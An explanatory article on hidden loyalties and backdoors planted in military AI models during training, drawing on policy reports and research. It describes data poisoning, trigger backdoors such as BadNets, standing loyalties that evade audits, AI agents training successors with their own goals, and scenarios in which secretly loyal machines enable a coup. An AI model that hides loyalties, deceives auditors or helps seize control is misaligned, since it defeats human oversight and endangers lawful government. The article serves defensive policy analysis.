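# Hidden loyalties planted in military AI models during training

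## How a military AI model is made and who can change it

A hidden loyalty is a disposition that someone secretly plants in an AI model so that it serves a particular person, group or state, called the principal. Armed forces now use AI models to write reports, identify targets and steer weapons. A model with a hidden loyalty could do this work well and still serve someone outside the lawful chain of command at a critical moment.

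In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a drone that works normally until its camera detects a particular marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage. The drone would hit every tank on a test range, because none of them carries the marker, but an enemy crew could paint the marker on its vehicles and drive past. This kind of planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the marker is its trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge such backdoors already technically feasible.

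Someone can plant a hidden loyalty in a drone's AI model without touching the drone, by tampering with the model during training. Many people take part in that training, which can happen months before the drone is used.

### From web data to the field

A model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does with any input. Training sets the weights. The developer's software gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. It repeats this an enormous number of times. No engineer picks the value of any single weight, but whoever picks the examples has a large influence on how the model behaves. Access to the training data can therefore be nearly as useful for changing a model as access to the model itself.

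The first and largest stage is pretraining. For a language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, the developer gathers trillions of words of web pages, books and code. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to add a poisoned example (a document meant to plant a behaviour) to this data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them, and users could then get round the model's safety limits. An outsider has little control over the outcome, because the developer's filters may remove the text or the model may learn nothing from it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore compare the method to "spray and pray". An employee who runs the filters is much better placed, because a slightly weakened filter will let other people's poisoned examples through.

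The open web probably matters less for the drone. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen write that developers often train image-recognition models on data from one domain. For a target recogniser that would mean labelled military footage, and the people to worry about are those who collect and store the footage and label the vehicles in it.

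In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of sample conversations, graded answers and tasks with a reward for success. This shapes how the model behaves towards its users. Most of the material is private, so an attacker generally needs somebody inside the company or a firm that supplies it with data. Banerjee and Aarne think such an attack may succeed more often than one through the web. The insider can study the filters beforehand, and companies probably vet this data less strictly because they expect strangers to poison web data but may not expect colleagues to poison their own. Members of the public could also interfere if the developer trains on users' ratings, since a group of users could keep rewarding the wrong answers.

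Then the armed forces, or a contractor, may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of their own examples. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department's policy was to adopt commercial models and customise them with its own data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Military data teams and contractors can therefore change the model, and company engineers may still be able to as well. The Decoder, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reported a Pentagon plan for secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data, such as surveillance reports. Until then models could read classified material but not learn from it. Company staff would need a security clearance to access the data, which the Pentagon would still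 own. Because the data is secret, fewer people could notice a strange example in it.

Fine-tuning also starts from the weights that the vendor delivers, with whatever those weights already contain.

Whoever loads the model file onto a server or drone at deployment could load a different file. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. They worry about this more than about someone editing the weights directly, because crude edits tend to damage the model's performance, and the developer can see the damage by comparing the model with saved earlier versions. An attacker could also swap the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before any user types a word, and the malicious prompt could itself contain the trigger. Against swaps, they recommend checksums, which are short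 fingerprints that software computes from the file, and a rule that several people must approve each release. These measures are sensible and inexpensive compared with most others, but a matching checksum only proves that the model in the field is the one that somebody approved. If the model was poisoned during pretraining, the approved file is poisoned too, and its checksum will still match.

Each update starts the process again. Stanley said the Pentagon would pay for a licence instead of owning the software, and that "we can just iterate inside of that license period", Defense One reported. Most office software is now bought this way. For a military model, it means that the version that passed acceptance tests in March may not be the version in use in June, and that the vendor keeps a legitimate channel for changing it.

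### Why nobody can read a model like a program

If a programmer hid the drone's behaviour in ordinary software, the code would have to contain an instruction such as "if the camera sees this pattern, do not fire." A reviewer could find that line, or at least notice that the file had changed since the last review, and ask who changed it.

A trained model has no malicious line of code to find. The training examples containing the marker shifted a great many weights by small amounts, and many of those weights also help the model tell a tank from a lorry. Someone who opens the file sees a long list of decimal numbers with nothing to distinguish the suspicious ones. Comparing it with last month's version does not help much, since ordinary training also changes the numbers. Banerjee and Aarne write that security tools can flag a modified program, whereas poisoned data becomes part of what the model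 has learned and leaves no obvious trace.

Testing can miss a backdoor. If an army tests its drone on 10,000 images and none contains the marker, a tampered model can get exactly the same score as a clean one. Testing another 10,000 images helps only if one of them contains the marker, and the attacker will have chosen a marker that testers are unlikely to think of. Specialists have tools for examining weights that can catch backdoors testing misses, but these tools reveal much less than a programmer can learn by reading code line by line.

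### What armed forces use in late 2026

The harm a hidden loyalty could do depends on the model's job, and military models now have very different jobs. Most of the public detail about these jobs comes from the United States.

The most widespread use of military AI is office work, done with general-purpose chatbots on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), an announcement by the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. At the end of August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government. ChatGPT Mil is a version of OpenAI's chatbot for sensitive but unclassified information, according to officials in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The department cleared Grok for the same class of information and recommended it for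 jobs like market research and supply chain management. By then the department counted over 1.7 million users among its more than 3 million personnel.

About half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Staff had also built some 100,000 agents on the platform, which are assistants that carry out tasks by themselves, and the Pentagon plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. A disloyal assistant at this level would affect office work, not the firing of weapons. It could slant a summary, leave a supplier out of a comparison, or put a subtle flaw into code. Each of these would be minor alone, but the same model would be doing them for hundreds of thousands of users.

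The main American decision-support system is Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which puts intelligence and targeting on one screen. According to CSIS, image-recognition models scan live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user selects one, compares the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result. Language models in the system answer questions and suggest courses of action. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. In earlier exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

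A person still gives the order, and this safeguard works better against false detections than missed ones. An officer can look at a box the system has drawn and see that it contains a school bus, but if the system misses a vehicle, there is no box to review. If a planted behaviour made the system overlook one side's vehicles, 20 people working at that speed would have little chance of noticing, while 2,000 might have had some.

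Maven also shows that a single system can depend on many suppliers. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency handled production of its image-recognition models, Palantir integrated the platform, and Anthropic supplied the language model, Claude, until a contract dispute led the Pentagon to order its vendors to drop it. Replacements are on the way. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, released in May 2026, announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, would deploy AI on classified networks.

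Autonomous weapons act on a model's output without a person approving the strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, probably the first deaths of this kind, and that autonomous machines killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The claim that AI identified the targets near Bakhmut comes from a Ukrainian drone maker with an interest in making the product sound capable. Still, autonomous weapons like the drone with the marker are already in use.

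As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a planted loyalty in a fielded military model. Banerjee and Aarne would have had good reason to cite one, but their example of a real-world attack is Pliny's trick on DeepSeek, which served no particular principal. The models with hidden loyalties that researchers have described come from the laboratory. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first ones, which were built at three sizes to test whether auditors could catch them.

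It is unclear how reassuring this is. A good backdoor stays dormant until its owner needs it, and a government that found one in its own weapons would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Outsiders also see little. In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren complained about how little the department tells Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

### Who could plant a loyalty

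Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely to plant a hidden loyalty. A state gains directly from an enemy drone that will not fire on its vehicles. It can poison public data from abroad, break into a developer's network or recruit an employee, and it has the budget to try all of these at once. The main deterrent is the risk that the victim traces the attack and retaliates. Terrorist groups might also try, but their limited skills would probably restrict them to crude poisoning of public data. Criminals are less likely to try because they have easier ways to make money.

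Banerjee and Aarne consider an attack by an insider, meaning someone with legitimate access, moderately likely. A junior engineer may work with the training data and the weights every day with little oversight. Some insiders would act for a foreign intelligence service, others out of ideology or a grudge. Prosecution may be a weaker deterrent than it looks, since Banerjee and Aarne note that no court seems to have tested whether American computer crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted. They are especially suspicious of executives, who can override security controls and explain away unusual requests. An executive or a domestic political faction might also want to use the model to take control of an automated force, a goal a foreign state could rarely have.

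*AI Integrity* does not give vendors their own category, but it should. Unlike an insider, who has to get around the company's rules, a vendor writes those rules. It also decides what the model should do, holds the weights and sends the updates, so a loyalty planted on its leadership's orders would look like ordinary work to its staff. The same goes for integrators, firms that sell labelled data, and foreign companies that publish their weights for anyone to download. If an army builds on one of those downloaded models, the company that published it is effectively a vendor, even without a contract.

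AI agents are the newest possible source of hidden loyalties, because they now do much of the training work at the leading companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, describes agents that write most of the research code, generate and filter pretraining data, and supply the reward signal in post-training. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. People check very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read about 50 of them, which is 0.0001% of agent activity or less by the report's estimate. These figures cover the companies' general development work and not the classified versions of their models, but the classified versions start from the same models.

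Banerjee and Aarne thought that current AI agents probably lacked the ability to tamper with a model, but they expected that to change soon. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues argued that the danger could begin now, citing agents that had already tried to hack outside companies and government websites. They worry most about an agent that has its own goals and trains its successor to share them. Strictly speaking, this is a hidden loyalty only if the agent itself counts as the principal.

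An agent that someone has already corrupted may be the more pressing case for an army. Developers increasingly train new models on text generated by older ones, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass its loyalty to new models through that text. The person who planted the loyalty would need access only once.

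## Triggered backdoors and standing loyalties

The drone that holds fire when it sees a marker has a very simple hidden loyalty, because the attacker fixed its one signal and one response in advance. A more capable model could have a standing loyalty, which needs no signal. If it had learned to favour a particular general, it could look for chances to help that general in whatever work its users gave it, and choose how to do so.

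### How broad a loyalty can be

There are many possible cases between these two. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) sorts hidden loyalties on two scales, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper by the research group Forethought. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to a model that assesses every situation for itself. Action breadth runs from one action fixed in training to any action the model judges helpful.

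Four military examples fill the corners:

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only on a signal** | A drone that ignores a marked vehicle | A coding agent that weakens software on one network |
| **Always active** | A planning aid that always favours one service chief | An agent that waits for a chance to help its principal |

A backdoored coding agent could write sound software everywhere except on one military network. The attacker can choose the network in advance but not the flaws, because the software may not exist yet. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a similar case in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence has poisoned a coding agent so that it adds subtle bugs when it recognises American software. They call this a basic backdoor, which slightly understates its sophistication, since the agent has to invent a flaw that fits each program.

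Suppose a planning aid is loyal to a service chief, such as the head of the navy. When staff officers ask it to compare ways of defending a coast, it always rates the navy chief's preferred plan slightly too high. This loyalty needs no trigger, and it takes little judgement to carry out because the model does the same thing every time.

The waiting agent might spend years drafting orders and managing access to systems without doing anything wrong. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, Banerjee (2026) describes such a model as always scanning for opportunities and taking any action it judges unlikely to be caught. Banerjee worries most about loyalties that are broad on at least one of the two scales, but those researchers have built so far are mostly narrow.

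A password can also switch on a broad loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a model that behaves normally until it sees the password and then uses all its abilities to pursue a hidden goal. In another case from the paper, the password removes the model's safety limits, and the model follows whatever instructions come next. This second model has no particular principal, so a sergeant who came across the password would become its principal.

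### A sticker on a stop sign

Researchers studied triggers long before they studied loyalties. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examined what could go wrong when a company pays someone else to train its model or downloads a finished one. In its scenario, the buyer tests the model on images the trainer has never seen and accepts it only if it scores well. The attacker therefore has to deliver a model that passes this test but misbehaves when the trigger appears.

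The buyer decides the model's design, so the attacker can't simply add a second network that watches for the trigger and takes over. The attacker has to train one ordinary network both to do its job and to respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. On clean images, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. With the pixel present, the network gave the attacker's chosen wrong digit more than 99.9% of the time.

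They then moved on to American road signs. They built three tampered networks, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The networks read 90% to 94% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87% to 90%, against 90% for an honest network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note down afterwards.)

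A buyer who checked accuracy for each type of sign, not just the average, might have become suspicious of the bomb version. It recognised only 76% of ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88% for the network without a backdoor. The flower version's drop was less than four points, which a buyer could easily attribute to chance.

The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained a tampered network on Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 75% on clean signs and 62% on signs with the sticker.

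A drone's target recogniser has to find several objects in each frame, which gives an attacker more options. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes earlier research on backdoors that make a detector mislabel an object, miss it or report one that is not there. The enemy crew with the painted marker wants the drone to miss its vehicle. A false detection could do more damage, because an autonomous drone might fire at it.

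### A reflex and a goal

The attacker who plants a backdoor has to choose the signal and the response during training, perhaps years before a battle. If the war breaks out somewhere else, or nobody can get the marker onto the vehicles, the work is wasted. With a standing loyalty, the attacker only has to choose a principal and a goal. A standing loyalty is therefore more useful in a crisis nobody foresaw, but the principal has less control over what the model does and may be unable to stop it.

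A standing loyalty also needs a much more capable model than a backdoor, which even a small network from 2017 could hold. To act on a standing loyalty, a model has to know who its principal is, recognise a chance to help, weigh the risk of discovery and pick a suitable action. A drone's target recogniser can do none of this, because it only turns images into labels. The loyalty would have to be planted in a larger model that plans the mission or directs a swarm.

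Banerjee and Aarne think capability is the main difference between a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty. They suggest the same poisoned data could produce a simple bias in one model and deliberate scheming in a more capable one. They doubted that any model could scheme for an attacker yet, but that judgement may be out of date.

Triggered backdoors and standing loyalties leave different evidence. A backdoor links a signal to a response, and that link is sometimes visible inside the model. In a tampered road-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons, the small computing units that make up a network, that fired only when the sticker was in the picture. They had made the sticker themselves, so they could compare images with and without it. A defender who does not know the trigger can try to find it by searching for a small change to an image that reliably flips the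 model's answer. Many tools that do this assume that each image has a single label, but according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, that assumption fails for models that detect many objects at once.

A standing loyalty can't be found by looking for a trigger, but it requires the model to treat one actor as special, and the number of plausible actors is limited. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and another 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. An army would have to add its own generals and ministers, but someone could still write down the full list, which is impossible for triggers.

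Checking each name takes a lot of work, though, because favouritism only shows up as a pattern across many situations, whereas a tester who guesses the right trigger sees the backdoor fire at once. The waiting agent might show no favouritism during a test. But it would still have to consider whether to act, and that might leave traces in its internal activity even when its output looks normal.

Backdoors tend to fail for ordinary reasons, such as mud covering the marker, an odd camera angle, or a similar pattern on another vehicle triggering the backdoor. A standing loyalty can fail by turning into a different loyalty. Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who wants Claude to nudge conversations about Korea towards Pyongyang's point of view. The training might instead attract attention by producing a model that supports authoritarian governments in general, or one that is malicious in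 many contexts, as happened when researchers trained models on insecure code.

Banerjee doubts that this will deter attackers, because the planted loyalties in published experiments mostly worked as intended. They did need careful training, though. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the loyalty spread to similar politicians when the training data contained no counter-examples. A similar mistake in training the planning aid might tie its loyalty to the navy chief's office instead of the person, so that once the chief retired, the model would favor the successor.

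### How hard is it to plant a goal?

Researchers disagree about how much training a standing loyalty would take. An online forum exchange about hidden loyalties, between a poster and a commenter, covers most of the argument.

A standing loyalty is probably much harder to plant in a model than a triggered backdoor. For a backdoor, the model only has to learn to respond to a trigger in a particular way, and about 250 poisoned documents can be enough. A loyalty has to carry over to situations that never came up in training. For example, an attacker might train a model to be unusually helpful to users who want to advance the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but the same model might do nothing for the party when it later writes code for an American drone programme.

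The commenter thought this was far easier than the author assumed, because the model already has the knowledge it needs. Suppose a prompt told a language model that it was secretly loyal to the party, and that an unexpected mention of bluebells was its cue to act. The model would already have learned who the party is, what it wants, how a secret loyalist behaves and when a mention of bluebells is out of place. It would do worse with the commenter's contrasting example, a fictional union of Birmingham pipefitters. Language models have also been trained on text about many propagandists, advertisers and disloyal employees. On this view, planting a loyalty only requires training the model to connect a cue to a role it can already play. The commenter cited researchers who had quickly trained a model to answer as Adolf Hitler on a signal, without teaching it who Hitler was.

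The author conceded that the model would not need to learn who its principal was, but still argued that playing a familiar character on cue is different from working out how to advance somebody's interests and doing so in every setting. The commenter saw no reason why either should be harder, and suspected that the best way to find out was to do the training.

The bluebells example is less convincing than it seems because a prompt stays in the model's context throughout its work, whereas a trained loyalty has to hold without a reminder. The example does show that an attacker who can replace a military model's system prompt may not need to tamper with its training.

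The closest thing to a test, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, favours the author. In it, a model learned a fixed trigger within about 900 samples, while a narrow loyalty took about 60,000 to work 70% of the time. However, many of those 60,000 samples taught the model when not to show the loyalty, and the models were small by today's standards, so a different experiment could give a very different ratio. A little evidence supports the commenter. In *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, experimenters widened a small model's narrow loyalty to cover more kinds of action. A project description by Alfie Lamerton and Joe Kwon for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still lists how broad a loyalty can become as an open question.

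The commenter's argument works best for famous principals. If it is right, loyalty to a major government or a well-known head of state could be easy to plant. Loyalty to an obscure colonel would be harder to plant, because the attacker would first have to teach the model who the colonel is and what he or she wants. Documents about the colonel would look odd in a military model's training data.

### Political slant and sabotage

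Not every tampered or biased model has a hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion is a wider category than hidden loyalty because it includes models poisoned to show a general political bias.

They consider bias the least worrying form of subversion. Anyone who asks enough political questions can detect a model that leans towards Beijing on every one. Removing the bias is harder, and people will disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Bias can still do harm in intelligence work, where a small, consistent lean could affect thousands of assessments.

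Some loyalties are open. If a model's published instructions put the defence minister's orders above everyone else's, officers and legislators can read them and object. Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, while secret ones need technical solutions. The planning aid could give the same advice whether its loyalty was open or secret. It has a hidden loyalty only if somebody planted the preference on purpose and did not disclose it.

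Intent can be hard to establish. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model, Grok 4, that consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Musk's company xAI, which built the model, acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended. If so, it was not a hidden loyalty, although users would have received the same answers either way.

Sabotage can degrade a model without making it favour anyone, for example by making a target recogniser worse at finding all vehicles, or a planning aid slow and unreliable. Banerjee and Aarne expect ordinary performance tests to catch this fairly easily, because the model is worse all the time. They also thought that states had little reason to attempt it yet, since AI was not central to weapons. That argument looks weaker now that American forces use Maven to find targets. States have sabotaged weapons programmes before,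 as with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

A single failure cannot show whether an attack took place, or which kind. A drone that misses a tank might have a poor recogniser, a sabotaged one or one with a backdoor, and investigators would need many cases to see whether the misses favoured one side. Even then, some attacks would be hard to classify. A recogniser deliberately made worse at spotting white vehicles would look sabotaged, but in a winter war where only one army paints its vehicles white, the flaw would work as a backdoor.

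## How a hidden loyalty could give a faction control of an automated force

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a small group. The group can almost never run a country alone, so it needs other people to follow its orders or at least stay out of its way. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. A soldier can tell a journalist about the plan or refuse to march on parliament. Robots with a hidden loyalty to the plotters would do neither, and nobody would have to recruit them.

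### Why coups have needed other people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, says that security forces can refuse an order as a whole organisation or as individuals. An article in War on the Rocks points out that American soldiers learn in training that they do not have to follow unlawful orders, whereas autonomous weapons will not disobey. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that a drone army would have too few "fingers on the button", The Decoder reported.

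Plotters do not need most of the army to succeed, though. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained this with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to join the winning side, and the plotters mainly need to convince everyone that they have already won. They might seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them, or gather the commanders, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait to see if anyone objects.

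Davidson therefore thinks that 10% of an automated force could be enough, as long as the rest did nothing during the crisis. A faction could also tamper with the government's machines to keep them out of the fight. The drone that ignores vehicles with a painted marker would be useful for this and needs only a simple backdoor.

### From the AI company to the coup

Forethought's scenario begins inside an AI company, long before an army buys its models. AI agents have taken over the engineering, so the chief executive no longer needs staff to cooperate. The executive tells the agents to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, and each generation then builds the same loyalty into its successor. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), governments know little about the models that companies use internally, which would help the plotters act quickly and in secret.

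The company does not have to make weapons itself. If its models are much better than anyone else's, defence contractors will use them to design drones and robots to keep up with competitors. The models could then plant the loyalty in the weapons they help to design. If inspectors examined the weapons much more closely than the models behind them, the models might instead leave the same subtle bug in many weapons and use it to take them over later.

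Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect armies to test the weapons carefully, but by the time testing starts, the loyal agents may already have put great effort into preparing the weapons to pass. If one company is far ahead, there may be nobody outside it who knows enough to check its work. Davidson added in the interview that engineers who planted a loyalty could teach the model to pass the company's own audit if they could read the auditors' code, which is a good reason to keep engineers and auditors apart.

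Military rivalry would then speed up deployment. An officer who warned about a robot coup would have no precedent to point to, while those who wanted to deploy quickly could point to the enemy's new drones.

Once enough machines with a hidden loyalty were in service, whoever they were secretly loyal to could order a coup at any time. In Forethought's fictional example, the US government puts all advanced AI work under a director called Nathan Reeves in 2030. Reeves has the AI workforce make every later system loyal to him, and no outside tester can detect the loyalty. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communication networks that contain it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House, and the generals cannot countermand the order.

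After seizing power, a human junta still needs people to go to work. Davidson mentioned a junta in Ghana that handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with it. Strikes would be much less effective against a ruler whose AI systems could do the strikers' jobs.

The story leaves out most of the ways the plan could fail. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argued that an executive whose model could deceive every auditor would have to wonder whether it was deceiving the executive too. He thought even a one-in-twenty chance of this should deter someone with a comfortable life. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could hold back a more sophisticated test that the model had never trained on. But he agreed that an executive who already feared losing control of the model would be slower to push it into the armed forces.

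### When the machines obey one leader openly

Reeves's robots have a hidden loyalty, but robots could also obey one person openly. In another Forethought scenario, as war approaches, the head of state insists that the army's new robots obey the commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, though nobody has tampered with them.

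Davidson thought a head of state would usually prefer AI that obeys them openly, because it is technically easier to build and there is no secret to discover. It may also be legal. Davidson thought a robot army loyal only to the president would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but he could not be confident that the text forbids it. A company executive or a foreign government has no such authority and would need secrecy, perhaps for a long time, because someone could apply a new test to a stored copy of the weights five years later. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up". That figure includes coups through open obedience as well as hidden loyalties, so the chance of a coup through a hidden loyalty would be lower.

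Legislators can fix an open rule by rewriting it. Forethought recommends that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders pass through several officials. Neither rule would stop Reeves, because his robots would ignore both when he called. Training robots to refuse illegal orders would not stop him either, and might help him. A robot allowed to refuse orders could reject the president's lawful order to defend the capital and give a plausible legal reason.

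### Four conditions for control

For a hidden loyalty to deliver control of a force, four things have to be true at once.

The faction needs enough of the force to run the compromised model, and how much is enough depends on what everyone else does, as Davidson's 10% figure shows. An executive planning a coup would also have to win the military contracts, and Davidson accepted that a coup would look much less promising if a rival company's model controlled half the force.

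The units must be able to act together. Armies have battalions and companies partly because no commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that robot swarms could coordinate on a much larger scale. If the plotters relied on a signal to start the units, they would have to send it over networks the army controls. Units with a standing loyalty could decide for themselves when to act, but they would all have to choose the same moment, because one robot that moved a week early would give the others away.

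The loyalty must stay hidden until then, through every test, exercise and update. This is difficult because many copies share it, and investigators who found it in one robot would know where to look in the rest. Existing tests may still miss it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who knew the principal's identity had a higher detection rate than those who did not, but it was still low.

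Finally, there may be no other force able to stop the machines. Gabon's president was back in office within days because French paratroopers intervened. A government might also have loyal police, a second armed service or older weapons without AI to use against the machines.

The four conditions are related. If one supplier were far ahead of the rest, its model would run more of the force, its machines would coordinate more easily, outsiders would struggle to audit them, and there would be fewer independent machines to resist. If the conditions were unrelated and each had an even chance of holding, all four would hold about 6% of the time. An army with a single dominant supplier is in a much worse position than that figure suggests.

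### One shared model or three independent ones

Suppose an army has 9,000 autonomous vehicles, and an attacker has a 10% chance of secretly planting a loyalty in any one model. (The 10% is invented to make the arithmetic easy.) If every vehicle runs a version of one base model, the attacker has a 10% chance of planting the loyalty in all of them. Now suppose instead that three companies each train one model independently, each model runs 3,000 vehicles, and the attacker tries to plant a loyalty in all three.

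| Vehicles under the attacker's control | One shared base model | Three independent models |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3,000 | 10% | 27% |
| At least 6,000 | 10% | 2.8% |
| All 9,000 | 10% | 0.1% |

With three models, the attacker is much less likely to control most of the force but more likely to control some of it. Whether the army is safer depends on what the clean vehicles do. If they would intervene, the attacker needs at least 6,000 vehicles, and the risk falls from 10% to under 3%. If they would sit idle while the generals argued, 3,000 vehicles could be enough, and buying from three companies would nearly triple the risk. Having three suppliers also gives an attacker who tries all three three chances of being discovered, an advantage the table leaves out.

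The figures for three models also apply only if the models share nothing. If three contractors fine-tuned the same base model and a hidden loyalty survived the fine-tuning, the army would in effect be relying on one model. Forethought warns of an AI workforce that looks varied but consists entirely of versions of one secretly loyal model. Something similar could happen if one company's coding agents wrote the software for all three suppliers.

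Davidson suggested putting two companies' models in the same robot, so that, for example, OpenAI's model could control it and Anthropic's could shut it down. An attacker would have to compromise both models to use the robot in a coup, which has a 1% chance if each model independently has a 10% chance of being compromised. But a foreign state that only wanted to disable the robot could compromise either one, so adding the second model would raise its chance of success from 10% to 19%. An army would have to weigh the risk of a coup against the risk of enemy sabotage.

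### Using rival models to check one another

Banerjee has asked when a secretly loyal AI could cause a catastrophe of any kind, including a coup. Three conditions have to hold together.

The loyalty condition requires that the attacker be able to train the model to serve the principal as intended. Banerjee thinks this is already possible or nearly so. The concealment condition requires the model to hide its loyalty from developers and overseers. Human sleeper agents can hide their thoughts and meet accomplices in private, but a developer can monitor a model's written reasoning and deny it private channels. Banerjee is least sure about this condition and expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

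The capability condition requires a model that is smart enough to help its principal and has a job that lets it do so. Banerjee thinks automating AI research, superhuman persuasion or control of physical machines would each be enough. Automated AI research worries Banerjee most because it will probably come first, and a loyalty could then spread from model to model, as in Forethought's scenario. Control of physical machines may take much longer. For a military coup, the capability condition covers three of the four conditions above: a large enough share of the force, coordination and the absence of effective opposition.

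Banerjee also argues that hidden loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental flaws in a model's goals, partly because they are uncorrelated across companies. If Anthropic's model secretly serves one person, OpenAI's probably doesn't, because the attacker would have had to get into both companies. A government could give Claude, Gemini and GPT the same problem and investigate any differences in their answers. Accidental flaws may be shared, since companies that find the same technical problem too hard will all get it wrong.

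Comparing models works better for some jobs than others. If three target recognisers look at the same image and one misses the tank, the disagreement is obvious. Three planning models will propose different ways of defending a coast for innocent reasons, so a slight preference for the navy chief's plan could easily go unnoticed. A loyalty that did nothing until the day of the coup would leave no discrepancies to find beforehand, so the other models would have to be monitoring on that day and be able to intervene.

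American forces have several AI suppliers, but not mainly so that the models can check one another. The official reason for clearing eight companies for classified networks was to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The army can have a choice of models without using any of them to check the others. The eight companies also may not supply eight independently trained models, since Oracle, the last to join, is mainly a database and cloud company.

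Banerjee argues that cross-checking would fail if one actor compromised every leading company, or if one company pulled so far ahead that no rival could check its work. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a large one. Cross-checking is therefore worth doing, Banerjee concludes, but probably not enough on its own. Breaking up the leader would be awkward, since antitrust law is not meant to punish a company for having the best product. Forethought adds that a company with a big enough lead in hacking might plant its own loyalties in its rivals' models, which would then no longer be independent.

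### Objections from today's armed forces

The strongest reason to doubt this scenario in 2026 is that armies still run mostly on people. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used generative AI to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of nine to twelve months, according to an official in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. But officers still issue the orders and soldiers carry them out. In Ukraine, people charge the autonomous drones, arm them and bring them to the front. A hidden loyalty in those drones could get soldiers killed, but small drones with short battery life cannot hold a capital city.

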